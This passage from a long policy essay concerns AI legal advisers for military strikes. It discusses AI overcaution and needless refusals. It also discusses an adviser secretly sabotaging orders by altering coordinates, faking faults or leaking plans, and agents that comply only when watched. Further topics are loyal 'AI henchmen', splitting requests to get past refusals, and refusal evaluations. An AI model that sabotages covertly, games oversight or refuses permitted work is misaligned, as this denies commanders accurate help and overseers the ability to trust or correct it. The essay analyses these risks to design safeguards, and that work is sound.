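In all these answers the adviser gave its best view of the law, and a commander could fairly ask why. Elected leaders are responsible for the country's safety and are entitled to have their position argued. Bauer writes that a policymaker who has to abandon an important policy for legal reasons will want those reasons to be "clear, beyond a reasonable argument". If lawyers can block a policy with a reading barely better than the alternative, they in effect control policy. The complaint is stronger against a language model, since nobody elected the company that trained it.

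Robert Jackson, Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, thought the president deserved "the benefit of a reasonable doubt as to the law". Britain's Attorney General's Office now gives ministers more than that. It tells lawyers to call a decision "proper and constitutional" whenever a government lawyer could properly argue for it in court, even if the government would very probably lose.

In *New government, new legal risk guidance*, Jonathan Jones, who ran the government's legal service when the first version of the guidance appeared in 2015, points out the danger in that phrase. A chance of losing above 70% could mean 99%. Ministers might conclude that they may properly do something that is 90% likely to be unlawful if nobody will ever take them to court. Much of the government's business does reach the courts, which can cancel an unlawful decision and have ministers make it again, but that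 remedy can't help people who have died in an air strike.

Judges are also unlikely to review most decisions made in the crises that concern Bauer, as the former OLC head Jack Goldsmith objects in *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering and the "Best View"* (2018). *National Security Lawyering* (DeRosa, 2018) gives the example of a lawsuit over an American drone strike in Yemen. A federal appeals court refused to decide the case in 2017 because it thought judges were not competent to say whether the use of force was justified.

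Bauer wants the looser standard only for crises, but neither critic thinks it would stay limited to them. Goldsmith observes that Libya posed no threat to the United States in 2011, yet the Obama administration relied on a merely "available" reading of the War Powers Resolution. DeRosa, who was the National Security Council's legal adviser under Obama, writes that most things in national security feel like a crisis. In an operations centre nearly every question is urgent, so an exception for urgent questions would cover most of an AI adviser's work.

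DeRosa defends the best view as a "regulative ideal", a goal that improves lawyers' work even when they can't reach it. Without it, she argues, there would be "little to guide the lawyers other than the preferences of policymakers". But the lawyers Bauer interviewed described another, personal guide, which was to ask themselves what they could put their name to or say with a "straight face". This test may restrain lawyers because they have reputations to protect, which a model does not.

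The best-view standard is also more useful in practice because it gives leaders more information. A leader can already see from a best-view answer that includes the strongest opposing argument whether a respectable case for the plan exists. A leader who hears only that "there is a respectable argument" can't tell whether the plan has a 15% or a 60% chance of being lawful. An AI adviser should therefore give its best view by default and, when asked, write an argument for the plan that is labelled as such.

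This does not fully answer Bauer's objection that the best view may be only slightly better than its rivals, or may not exist. Goldsmith ends up somewhere between the two standards and calls his position "squishy". He notes that OLC promises only *its* best understanding of the law, so others may differ. An AI adviser should likewise present its view as its own best understanding, especially if a whole army relies on it. It should give a figure near 50% when the question is that close, and it should mention any serious disagreement among specialists.

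Elected leaders could also decide in advance how much legal doubt they will accept, so that the adviser only has to estimate how much there is. The House of Lords Constitution Committee has suggested judging legal risk by a "necessary degree of confidence", according to Local Government Lawyer, because nobody can say exactly when an argument becomes "respectable". A ministry might, for example, require at least 70% confidence that a strike on an occupied building is lawful. Commanders would then know which number to press for, so the ministry would have to watch for estimates that cluster just above 70%.

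### The cost of too much caution

Suella Braverman, Britain's Attorney General in 2022, complained that government lawyers were "too cautious in their advice" and had hampered ministers "needlessly". Local Government Lawyer's *Attorney General to issue amended guidance for government lawyers on legal risk* reports that she wanted to get away from a "computer says no" approach. An AI adviser could easily take that approach and refuse by default.

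Caution can also lead to deaths in the apartment-block case. The guns kill five or six soldiers a day. On average, less than one soldier would die during a three-hour wait for the missile, and using it instead of the bomb would save about 12 residents. But if the adviser opposed both strikes until a drone had watched for another night, five or six more soldiers would probably die. The law requires only feasible precautions. An adviser that recommends a delay should say what harm the delay is likely to cause, and it shouldn't tell a commander with ten minutes left to consult a qualified lawyer unless one is available.

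An adviser that objects to everything also stops being informative. Suppose it objects to 90% of unlawful strikes and 10% of lawful ones, and a commander thinks a particular strike is as likely to be lawful as unlawful. An objection should raise the commander's estimate that the strike is unlawful from 50% to 90%. If the adviser instead objects to 80% of lawful strikes, its objection should raise the estimate only to 53%. A commander could reasonably ignore such an adviser, and would then miss the warning about the apartment block.

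Some attempts to cure sycophancy seem to have produced the opposite fault. In Parikh's tests, 35 of the 106 models agreed significantly less often when the user added "right?" than when the user asked neutrally. Claude Fable 5's agreement fell by 32 points. The user's phrasing still swayed these models, which agreed more when the user sounded unsure and at least as much when the user announced a decision. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less after "right?" but 48 points more after "I've settled on it". In Bhalla and Gligorić's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to contradict confident users, and the five steps made it do so more. A commander who writes "This is lawful, right?" about a lawful strike could get a refusal because of the phrasing.

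Candour does not necessarily drive people away. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who moved to other products because they wanted a more neutral or direct assistant. Others stayed and learned to ask questions without hinting at the answer they preferred. Needless caveats are more likely than candour to make people switch models. Anthropic's constitution describes the risk of Claude being overly cautious as "just as real" as the risk of it being harmful.

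A good test for a caveat is whether it could change what the commander does. "The file gives no source for the evacuation" passes, because the commander can send a drone to check. A general warning that AI systems can make mistakes fails, because it applies equally to every answer. If the relay stood alone in a field and the night's footage showed nobody near it, the whole answer could be, "Lawful (98%). No civilians in the blast area as of 01:30."

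Michael Mukasey, George W. Bush's last attorney general, observed that national security lawyers have long swung between aggression and timidity. Dunn argues in *Going Forward* that lawyers should learn what drives these swings so that they can dampen them, rather than ask which extreme is better. A developer that retrains a language model after a scandal can cause the next swing by overcorrecting, so each new version would need checking for unjustified refusals as well as unjustified approvals.

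## Whether it should keep helping after its advice is rejected

The commander in the apartment-block case reads the adviser's assessment, which gives a 70% chance that the bomb strike would be unlawful, decides to go ahead, and tells the adviser, "Write the strike order." Models on military networks also draft orders and timetables, so the adviser may have to decide whether to help with an operation it has just advised against. It can write the order, write it and record an objection, decline, or report the matter to a higher legal authority. The right choice depends mainly on how clear the law is.

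### When the law is open

Suppose the adviser had put the chance that the strike was unlawful at only 55%, because it gave the residents' safety slightly more weight than the commander did. Many competent military lawyers would share the commander's view, and the adviser should write the order. The law leaves judgements of proportionality largely to the commander, who also answers for the result. The adviser's assessment is already on file, so it need not repeat its doubts in every draft. Declining would turn a small difference of opinion into a veto, and reporting every such difference would overwhelm the lawyers at higher headquarters with cases they could not settle any better.

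### When the adviser thinks the operation unlawful but others disagree

The choice is harder when the adviser puts the chance that a strike is unlawful at 70%. If its estimates are accurate, seven in ten such strikes are unlawful, and drafting the orders for those seven helps kill people who should have lived. The other three are lawful, and obstructing them may lead to soldiers' deaths. An adviser that stays involved can still suggest a smaller weapon or a medical team on standby. If it withdraws, the commander can turn to another model that hasn't checked where the residents are.

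Human lawyers have made different choices when their advice was rejected. After Britain's Attorney General approved the invasion of Iraq, Elizabeth Wilmshurst resigned from the Foreign Office, while Michael Wood, who also thought the invasion unlawful, stayed. The American rules for lawyers forbid them to assist conduct they *know* is criminal. A judge advocate who is 70% confident that an operation is criminal does not know that it is, so the rules leave some choice about whether to keep helping.

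An AI adviser should by default record its objection and keep helping, because its estimate may be poor and a person still has to sign the order. If there is time, it should first ask a higher legal office for a ruling. It should not write that the strike is lawful, since that would contradict its own assessment. A ministry could reasonably be stricter and require staff to write any lethal order themselves if the adviser considers it, say, 80% likely to be unlawful. This would take a few more minutes and ensure that the order's author is someone a court can punish.

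### Manifestly unlawful orders

Courts developed the duty to disobey from extreme cases. In 1918 a German submarine sank a hospital ship, the *Llandovery Castle*, and then fired on the lifeboats. A German court convicted two of the submarine's officers in 1921, reasoning that everyone knew it was a crime to kill defenceless people in lifeboats. In 1956 Israeli border police shot dozens of villagers at Kafr Qasim who were coming home from work, unaware of a new curfew. The court that tried the police wrote that a "black flag" flies over a manifestly unlawful order. Lieutenant William Calley claimed he killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam on a captain's orders. An American military appeals court held in 1973 that such orders are no defence if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known they were unlawful.

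The duty to refuse orders is deliberately narrow. American military law presumes that orders are lawful, and a soldier who refuses a lawful one can go to prison. A private doesn't have to work out whether 18 expected deaths are too many to justify striking one relay. But if a drone showed six wounded residents crawling out of the ruined block, and the commander ordered a second bomb so that nobody could describe the first, any soldier would have to refuse.

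No treaty or statute requires a language model to refuse, but the adviser should still decline to help with the operation. It should say plainly that it is declining and refuse even minor tasks, such as calculating the aircraft's fuel. If a pilot asks whether to obey, it should answer no. Justice Department approval should not change this, or an administration could make any crime look legally disputed by finding one lawyer to approve it.

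### What a lawyer can do and a model cannot

| Step | Judge advocate | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Decline a task | Yes | Yes, if its training and instructions allow it |
| Withdraw from the matter | Yes, though a superior may order the lawyer to continue | Only within one conversation |
| Report upward | Yes, through the chain of military lawyers | Only through a channel the organisation has opened |
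| Resign | Yes, but an officer may have to wait for approval | No |

Resigning shows colleagues how serious an adviser's objection is because the adviser gives something up, as Wilmshurst did when she left a career of almost 30 years. A model loses nothing by refusing, and the commander can open a new conversation. Its objection therefore needs a written record that the commander cannot delete.

### The proposal for law-following AI

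A government that wants to commit a crime needs soldiers, police officers and officials to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. In *Law-Following AI* (Fordham Law Review, 2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that this safeguard will weaken if governments replace those people with obedient AI agents, meaning systems that can do anything an expert can do at a computer, not just answer questions. They propose that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break the law for their principals. This duty would cover at least core criminal and constitutional law, and anyone who wanted to deploy an agent in government would first have to show that it met this standard.

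They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that is loyal to its principal and obeys the law only when breaking it would do the principal more harm than good, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. Human henchmen fear prison and may testify against their boss for a lighter sentence, but an AI henchman would do neither, and its owner could erase its memory. In one of the article's scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is behind in the polls secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate the rival candidate.

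In a second, more ordinary example, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the statute applies only to a "person" and the state itself may be immune.

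O'Keefe and colleagues probably overstate how much the fear of punishment restrains officials in national security, where an OLC opinion already removes much of that fear. But human officials also have consciences, and a government cannot assume that an agent built only for loyalty would have anything similar.

The article leaves open how an agent should act when the law is uncertain. If the agent relied on its own reading of the law, it might reach eccentric conclusions and disrupt the legal order by acting on them. It could instead predict what a court would decide, as federal judges do when a state's courts haven't settled a point of state law. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, such as a chance to bribe the judge or obtain a pardon. Predicting court decisions would also be little help with air strikes, which courts seldom review.

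O'Keefe and colleagues are also willing to let an agent take some actions that may turn out to be illegal, since nobody expects perfect obedience from people. They ask, without answering, whether Congress could require agents to refuse when the president has interpreted the law differently. The answer matters for the strikes on suspected drug boats, because an agent bound by OLC's opinions would help with them, while one that followed its own reading of the law might refuse. A duty to refuse only manifestly unlawful orders avoids most of these problems, but it would also permit a good deal of illegal conduct that O'Keefe and colleagues want to prevent.

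### Mistakes, deception and the letter of the law

A model that refuses can be wrong about the law or the facts. More than forty scholars discussed this and other dangers at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. In a case study on the law of armed conflict, they point out that a weapon with loose rules would kill civilians, while one that wrongly refused to engage a lawful target could endanger the troops relying on it. They add that some of the law's main terms, such as "military advantage", are very hard to define formally.

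Wrong refusals have already caused trouble outside the military. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Live in the Future's blog post *The Alignment Tax* quotes the company as saying that leading commercial models refused to analyse the attack. The models' safeguards could not distinguish the investigators from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines.

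Even an accurate adviser would produce many false alarms if criminal orders are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 serves a manifestly unlawful order, and the adviser refuses 99% of those requests and 0.1% of lawful ones. In a million requests, it would rightly refuse 99 and wrongly refuse about 1,000, so only 9% of its refusals would be correct. This is tolerable if a refusal just passes the task to a human officer, who can look at the facts and do the work within minutes, but not if it stops the operation.

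A principal or an enemy can also deceive the adviser. The commander who wants to kill the wounded residents could describe them as gunmen leaving the building. An enemy who got into the network could plant a report that a missile battery was an orphanage. The duty to refuse gives no protection against the first lie, and the enemy would be exploiting that duty with the second. Human soldiers can be deceived in the same ways, but they can sometimes check what they are told by looking for themselves.

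Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, raises a problem with training an agent to obey the law. If it is trained on the letter of the law, it may look for an action that satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose, much as OLC did with the torture statute in its interrogation memorandum. It could be trained on the law's purpose instead, but it would then need the moral and social judgement that the proposal was meant to avoid by relying on law.

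Hernandez Delgado also fears "performative compliance", where an agent obeys the law in tests and breaks it once supervision weakens. The paper's remedies are tests that look for this change, training that makes lawful conduct part of the model's character, and monitoring after deployment. Only monitoring would catch an agent that passed every test dishonestly.

The workshop reached no consensus, but few participants disputed that the threat of lawsuits would restrain a government's AI agents less than its human officials. Some worried that placing legal duties on the software would draw attention away from the companies that make it. Others suggested that an agent should owe duties to the public, or even to the Constitution, as well as to whoever instructs it. Military lawyers already accept a modest version of this idea when they treat the service as their client rather than the colonel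 they advise.

### Whether refusal gives companies a veto

A company that trains a model to refuse gains some influence over an elected government. The Pentagon took this objection seriously enough to blacklist Anthropic over its restrictions on use. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that legislatures make the law, so an agent that follows it defers to voters more than one that follows its developer's values. The reply works well for murder, which every legislature forbids, but it is weaker on disputed questions, because the developer's training influences which reading of the law the model adopts.

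The government also remains free to give the task to a person. That is a good answer while AI does only part of the work, but it would be weaker if a headquarters could no longer function without its models. Some soldiers will obey a doubtful order even when others refuse, but copies of one model are likely to refuse together, so a single mistake in training could stop an entire army. *Law-Following AI* identifies a similar danger in letting one judge change how every agent interprets a law, and suggests sending such disputes to a panel of randomly chosen judges.

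### What developers' rules allow

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector. Claude may tell its principals that it disagrees and decline to take part. It may not deceive them, sabotage the work, secretly do it badly, or resist shutdown or retraining. The constitution also warns against using refusal as leverage. For example, Claude could decline to write the strike order, but it should not withhold the medical plan until the commander cancels the strike.

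Anthropic's constitution lists a few things that Claude must never do, whatever the argument for them. One is to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control. Anthropic reasons, much as O'Keefe and colleagues do, that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and that Claude should be one of the "many hands" that can refuse. The list doesn't cover an order to bomb six wounded people, so Claude would have to rely on its own judgement to refuse it. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models and allows for specialised models that it doesn't cover, so a military version might follow different rules.

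OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec says the company's models should never facilitate war crimes, torture or mass surveillance. It also bars them from appointing themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. A model that will not do a task properly must say so rather than pass off poor work as its best. Because a war crime is not a lawful use, these rules seem compatible with a contract for "all lawful uses", at least when an order is plainly criminal.

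### Refusing openly and resisting in secret

An adviser could resist more effectively by hiding what it was doing. It could change a digit in the target's coordinates, falsely report that the aircraft had a fault, or send the plan to a newspaper. If the order really was to kill wounded civilians, any of these might save them, whereas after an open refusal the commander might just use another model.

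Secret resistance is easier to justify when the person resisting can check the facts. In 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in occupied Copenhagen, warned Danish politicians that the Nazis were about to round up the country's Jews, and about 7,000 people escaped to Sweden. Few would say that he should only have recorded an objection. But he had lived in Denmark for years, knew the officials who were planning the round-up and could check what they said. The adviser has only the information it is given, which somebody may have planted to provoke it into resisting secretly.

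If the adviser openly refuses and is wrong, the mistake is easy to correct. The commander can produce the missing evidence, ask a human lawyer or give the job to someone else. If the adviser secretly changes the coordinates, nobody knows there is a mistake to correct, and the bomb may land on a building that no one has checked. A leak also can't be undone. If the adviser in the earlier example leaked every plan it judged manifestly unlawful, about ten of every eleven leaks would expose a lawful operation to the enemy.

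Secret resistance would also make the adviser's honest answers less useful. A commander who knew it sometimes lied for good reasons would have to wonder whether it was lying each time it called a strike unlawful or a road impassable.

Anthropic accepts that it could in principle be right for Claude to report severe wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, after exhausting other options. The constitution rules this out in practice for now because Claude's judgement is not good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still report concerns through a channel that an authorised principal has opened for that purpose. So if a ministry automatically copies its adviser's objections to a higher legal office, the adviser is not leaking when it objects.

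### Whether current models refuse

Researchers have tested refusal more often on requests to repress citizens than on unlawful military orders. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall put 138 authoritarian requests to five models in March 2026. Some were direct, such as one for a facial recognition system to identify protest organisers. Others were phrased in euphemisms, spread over several messages, or hidden in a document or computer program. Other models scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as resistance.

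Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. But all five almost always complied when asked to make a routine change to a program with an obviously repressive purpose. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a database of citizens' "social credit" without questioning what the database was for.

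This weakness matters more for a military adviser than the direct refusals do. GenAI.mil reportedly told a user that killing shipwrecked survivors would be illegal, but the same model might still convert a list of their positions into the format a drone's software needs. If the model refused a strike order, the commander could split it into a dozen such tasks without lying.

Later models seem to do better. Live in the Future copied scores from the test's public leaderboard on 20 July 2026, when it covered 20 models and 103 requests that Hall had kept unpublished. These are some of the results:

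| Model | Share of requests resisted |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.7% |

When a series of coding tasks gradually became harmful, Claude Fable 5 resisted 22 of 24 requests and GLM 5.2 resisted one of 21. The blog's figures for another model, Llama 4 Maverick, contradict each other, so the scores should be treated with some caution. If they are roughly right, models from the three companies that supply GenAI.mil differed widely, and an officer whom one model refused had a fair chance of getting help from another. The military versions may behave differently, and the companies have since released newer models.

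Live in the Future argues that high scores indicate models too timid to be useful. The test cannot show this, because it contains only requests that a model should resist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives some evidence against the claim. In the company's own tests, that model cooperated with misuse less than any other and also had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests.

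High scores may partly reflect training on the test. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reported in May that Anthropic was using the test to train Claude as well as to evaluate it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 states only that the test inspired one of its measures, which covers help with coups, election tampering and political surveillance. The measure is part of a wider audit of about 2,600 sessions, in which another model tries to draw out bad behaviour. The audit found that Opus 4.8 still occasionally complied with extreme requests, including some for help with weapons, even when the other model used no elaborate trick.

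Hall sent the requests without a system prompt, but a ministry would write its own and could use it to declare the operation lawful. In a reply to readers on Free Systems, Hall agreed that determined officials will probably get around a model's safeguards, because they can hire people who are good at it. Hall still thinks the safeguards may help as part of a wider system for detecting abuse. A commander who has to try five models and disguise the request leaves more evidence than one who gets the order written on the first attempt.

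## Arrangements that keep the adviser independent

Since 2004, federal law has forbidden Pentagon officials to interfere with military lawyers' advice, and in 2005 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) adopted written rules for its own opinions. Clients have since bypassed both. Most such protections have a rough equivalent for a language model, and the equivalents are likely to fail in many of the same situations.

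### What the statutes protect

Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, "no officer or employee of the Department of Defense may interfere" with Army lawyers' ability to give independent legal advice. This protects both the Judge Advocate General, who heads the Army's lawyers and advises its secretary and chief of staff, and the judge advocates who advise commanders in the field. Baker and colleagues describe parallel provisions for the other services and for the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

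The ban on interfering with a judge advocate's legal advice binds only people who work for the Defense Department. A White House aide or a Justice Department lawyer can pressure a judge advocate without violating it. In NBC's account of the boat strikes, lawyers from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) were among those who overruled Southern Command's objection. The ban doesn't require anyone to seek a judge advocate's advice, doesn't mention dismissals, promotions or postings, and sets no penalty.

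Rank can decide whether a lawyer hears the question. When government lawyers were approving harsh interrogation after 2001, the judges advocate general were two-star officers. A defence official quoted by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, said that a two-star officer at a high-level meeting sits "against the wall", and that some meetings admit only officers with three or four stars. Congress required three stars for the posts in 2008 and dropped the requirement in the defence act for 2017. The services kept the higher rank until 2025, when two-star officers took over.

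Congress responded to Hegseth's 2025 dismissals in the defence act for 2026, as Defense One's *Pentagon would have to explain future JAG firings under NDAA provision* (2025) reported. If a Judge Advocate General loses the post before the end of the four-year term, the secretary must now tell the armed services committees within five days and explain why, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §7037*. The notice can arrive after the lawyer has gone, and the secretary does not need a good reason, so "loss of confidence" would presumably be enough.

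### Proposals for stronger protection

In May 2026 Protect Democracy proposed that Congress restore the Judge Advocates General to three-star rank and allow their dismissal only for good cause. It also wants them to have sole authority over the careers of the lawyers below them.

A president would probably challenge the good-cause rule as an intrusion on the power to command. The Supreme Court struck down similar protections for the heads of two civilian agencies in 2020 and 2021, although neither case involved the armed forces.

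The proposal on careers matters more for advice on particular strikes. Baker and colleagues explain that the judges advocate general do not advise field commanders on operations, so the lawyer who has to tell a commander no is usually a major or a colonel. Writing from inside the corps, Cohen (2025) argues in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* that Army lawyers' ethical conflicts arise most often in national security law, and that the Army should remove them. Ending the commander's control over the lawyer's next posting would remove one of these conflicts. But if a secretary can still install a compliant Judge Advocate General, the same change would let that officer reward or punish every lawyer in the service. The careers proposal is therefore safe only alongside the good-cause rule, which is the proposal most likely to fail in court.

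### The Office of Legal Counsel's rules for itself

In December 2004, a few months after the interrogation memorandum leaked, nineteen former OLC lawyers published ten principles for the office. *Principles to Guide the Office of Legal Counsel* (Dellinger, Johnsen, Moss and colleagues, 2004) rejected writing "merely plausible legal arguments" for whatever the client wants. Johnsen (2007) later urged every administration to endorse the principles or publish its own.

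The office issued its first set of best practices in May 2005, under Steven Bradbury. In 2010 it replaced them with the memorandum by David Barron, who had signed the principles in 2004. The principles and the two sets of best practices agree on much of the procedure and differ most on secrecy.

| Rule | Dellinger and colleagues, 2004 | Office of Legal Counsel, 2005 | Office of Legal Counsel, 2010 |
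|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the request | In writing where possible, with the agency's own legal view | Detailed analysis from the agency, but not from the White House Counsel or Attorney General | Same as 2005 |
| Consultation | All affected agencies, if time allows | Agencies with expertise, such as the State Department on treaties | Agencies with expertise or a special interest |
| Second review | Two deputies clear all advice (offered as one good method) | A second deputy reads formal opinions | Same as 2005 |
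| Drafts outside the office | Not covered | Usually go to the Attorney General's office and the agency that asked | Usually stay inside |
| Publication | Presumed, unless there are strong reasons against | Confidentiality is especially important on the president's powers as commander in chief | Presumed for significant opinions, except classified ones and some others |

Each rule makes some form of pressure harder to apply. A written request shows who narrowed the question and which facts they supplied. Consultation brings in people who know of contrary evidence or law, as consulting the State Department's lawyers would have done in 2002. Keeping drafts inside the office gives the client fewer chances to ask for changes. The former OLC lawyers also warned against giving advice after the government has acted, when the pressure to defend its actions is strong. OLC signed its opinion on the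 boat strikes three days after the first strike.

The exceptions weaken the rules where the pressure is strongest. The White House Counsel, who speaks for the most powerful client, does not have to send a legal analysis. The detailed procedure also applies only to formal written opinions, although oral advice and emails bind the executive branch too. In 2011, OLC wrote a formal opinion approving the start of the Libya operation, but nobody asked it for one on the later question of "hostilities", so President Obama avoided the procedure without breaking any rule.

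A second reader may also lack the power to stop an opinion, as Patrick Philbin found with the interrogation memorandum.

### Whether the protections changed any decisions

Renan (2020) points out that legal constraint is hard to tell apart from political calculation. When a president decides against bringing Guantanamo detainees to the United States, a lawyer may have stopped the transfer, or the president may have feared the voters. Also, most accounts of lawyers' influence come from lawyers.

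The best evidence comes from the officials whom government lawyers advise. In *Lawyering the Presidency*, Pearlstein (2022) surveyed 38 former officials who had worked in non-legal posts on decisions about military force under George W. Bush and Obama. Asked whether they should know or seek the lawyers' view before an operation, 27 of the 28 who answered said yes. More than half of the 38 had at least once been surprised by the lawyers' advice or told no outright. One official said that a policy made without lawyers was certain to get "derailed during legal review".

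These officials were not typical. Pearlstein found them through referrals, 16 had law degrees, and people who respect lawyers may have been more willing to take part. But only about 163 officials were eligible, so at least 12% of them (20 of 163) had such an experience, even if none of the other 125 did. That is enough to reject the claim that legal advice is always a formality, but it doesn't show that a particular rule made the difference.

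The survey also found that legal advice can push officials towards using force. Some officials wanted the president to ask Congress before acting. Pearlstein argues that a lawyer who told them a vote was unnecessary could unintentionally persuade them to drop the idea. Others wanted a respectable legal reason to avoid an operation, and would lose it if the lawyer said the operation was lawful. Pearlstein therefore recommends that lawyers give officials the best case on each side when the law is unsettled. Pearlstein also doubts that more transparency alone would restrain presidents.

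The Office of Legal Counsel's rules have a poor record of holding up when the White House wants something badly. In 2005, Steven Bradbury signed new opinions on CIA interrogation in the same month that he wrote the rules. The critical blogger emptywheel argues in *Steven Bradbury Breaking His Own Rules Even as He Writes Them* (2010) that those opinions broke at least two of the rules, those against judging past conduct and against issuing broad, abstract opinions.

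On 1 April 2026, OLC advised the White House Counsel that the Presidential Records Act, which has required presidents to preserve their official papers since Watergate, was unconstitutional. In *A New Low?*, Shaub (2026), a former OLC lawyer, compares the opinion with the best-practices memorandum that OLC gave new lawyers when Shaub joined. Under that memorandum, lawyers should avoid abstract questions, but no particular dispute called for this opinion. They should also depart from earlier opinions only with care, but this opinion reversed a position OLC had held since 1978. OLC dismissed as "wrong" a Supreme Court decision upholding a similar earlier law. Its 52-page opinion never mentioned the constitutional clause that lets Congress make rules for federal property, although the Justice Department had relied on that clause to defend the earlier law.

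On 20 May a federal judge called the Presidential Records Act "likely constitutional" and ordered most White House staff to follow it, according to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026). The rules had not prevented the opinion, but they gave Shaub a public standard to judge it by, and a court could limit the damage. Neither public scrutiny nor a court order works as a remedy for a secret opinion on an air strike.

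Good procedure also doesn't help if the client stops asking for advice. Lawfare's *More on the Decline of OLC* concludes that OLC lost influence over national security during Obama's presidency, when the stricter 2010 rules were in force. *Rubber Stamp or Rule of Law*, by the federal government watchdog POGO, argues that OLC has approved illegal actions under both parties despite promising to give its best understanding of the law.

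### Control of the instructions

A ministry can stop commanders from rewriting an AI adviser's system prompt by giving an office outside the operational chain of command sole authority to change it. The judges advocate general are the obvious candidates in the US forces, because they have no operations of their own to get approved. The services already make some prosecution decisions independent of commanders. Since December 2023, special prosecutors who answer to the civilian service secretaries have decided whether to prosecute murder, rape and certain other serious crimes.

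Two lawyers could sign every change to the prompt, much as lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel sign a control sheet for each opinion. Each answer would carry the prompt's version number, so an officer could see whether the instructions had changed since an earlier answer. This protects against a commander changing the instructions. It fails if the secretary appoints lawyers who will sign anything, or if the supplier retrains the model without changing the prompt.

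To help keep the adviser independent, the law could require the ministry to tell the legislature within five days whenever it changes the adviser's standard or replaces the model, and to give its reasons. Legislators could check those reasons more easily than the reasons for dismissing a general, because they could have the old and new versions answer the same questions.

The existing ban on interfering with judge advocates probably doesn't protect an AI adviser's prompt, because a model is not a judge advocate. An official who rewrote the prompt to favour approvals would arguably break the law only if the change hampered a human lawyer who relied on the model.

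### A dated, complete library

The adviser should answer from a legal library that records each document's date, status and issuer. When a regulation lapses or an office withdraws an opinion, the librarian keeps the old text and marks it as superseded. The Air Force could have done this with its 55 years of opinions. The library should also hold the main authorities against the government's positions, so that the model has access to more than the favorable opinions a staff officer uploads.

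Giving the model a library of sources addresses the pressure created by supplying or withdrawing them, but the library cannot include an opinion that the government keeps secret even from most of its own lawyers. Even a complete library doesn't ensure that the model finds the relevant passage or gives it proper weight. OLC had access to every relevant source when it left the property clause out of its opinion on presidential records.

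OLC's paralegals check that every citation in an opinion is accurate, but this cannot reveal a missing authority. Lawyers could list the authorities that an AI adviser must address in any answer on a given subject. An answer on the president's power to override a statute in wartime would go back for revision if it ignored *Youngstown*. The list would need regular updating, and a model could learn to mention each case in a sentence and then ignore it.

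### Questions, users and a second model

Someone who doesn't know which answer the commander wants should write the question for the AI adviser. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, a separate model wrote it. Nearly everyone in a headquarters knows what the commander wants, so the drafter should work elsewhere, perhaps as a duty lawyer at another command. Staff would send the drafter a form with the same fields for every strike, including the source and date of each fact.

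In blind drafting, staff enter the facts on a form, and a drafter who does not know which answer the commander wants uses it to write the question for the model. This keeps hints about the preferred answer out of the question and exposes repeated requests, because the drafter would recognise the fifth form about the same building. However, the staff still choose the facts, and they could leave out a school next door without the drafter knowing. Blind drafting also adds a delay, and a commander with two minutes to decide will want to go straight to the model.

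Training is cheaper and covers those urgent cases. Kwik recommends it alongside technical fixes for sycophancy. Staff can learn in an afternoon to write "Would this attack be lawful?" instead of "We've settled on the bomb, right?" They can also learn to ask what evidence supports an answer. This should reduce accidental pressure, but it won't stop officers from pressuring the model deliberately. It may even help those who want an approval, by teaching them which phrases sway the model.

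A second model, given the same file and library, can argue against the adviser's conclusion. If the adviser approves a strike, the second model looks for the best reason to think it unlawful, such as an unsupported fact, a missing case or a less destructive weapon. If the adviser objects, the second model argues that the strike is lawful. The commander then gets both sides, as Pearlstein recommends for officials. This guards against unchecked premises and reasoning backwards from a wanted answer.

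Using a second model to oppose the first works poorly if both make the same mistakes. Suppose each overlooks a serious legal flaw in 10% of unlawful strikes. If their errors were independent, both would overlook it in 1% (0.1 × 0.1). But if the second model misses 60% of the flaws the first missed, both fail in 6% of cases (0.1 × 0.6). Two copies of one model are especially likely to share errors. Getting the second model from a different supplier would help somewhat, and a human opponent would help more in the most important cases.

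Readers may also learn to ignore the second model if it objects to everything, so it should be free to report that it found no serious counterargument. A reviewer should occasionally check whether the model stopped looking too soon.

### Records and copies

Every question, answer, uploaded file and prompt version should go into a log that nobody at the headquarters can alter. In one common method, a computer gives each entry a short code, called a hash, calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's code. If someone changes an old entry, its code no longer matches, and neither do the codes that follow. An office elsewhere keeps a copy of the latest code, so nobody can recalculate all the codes undetected.

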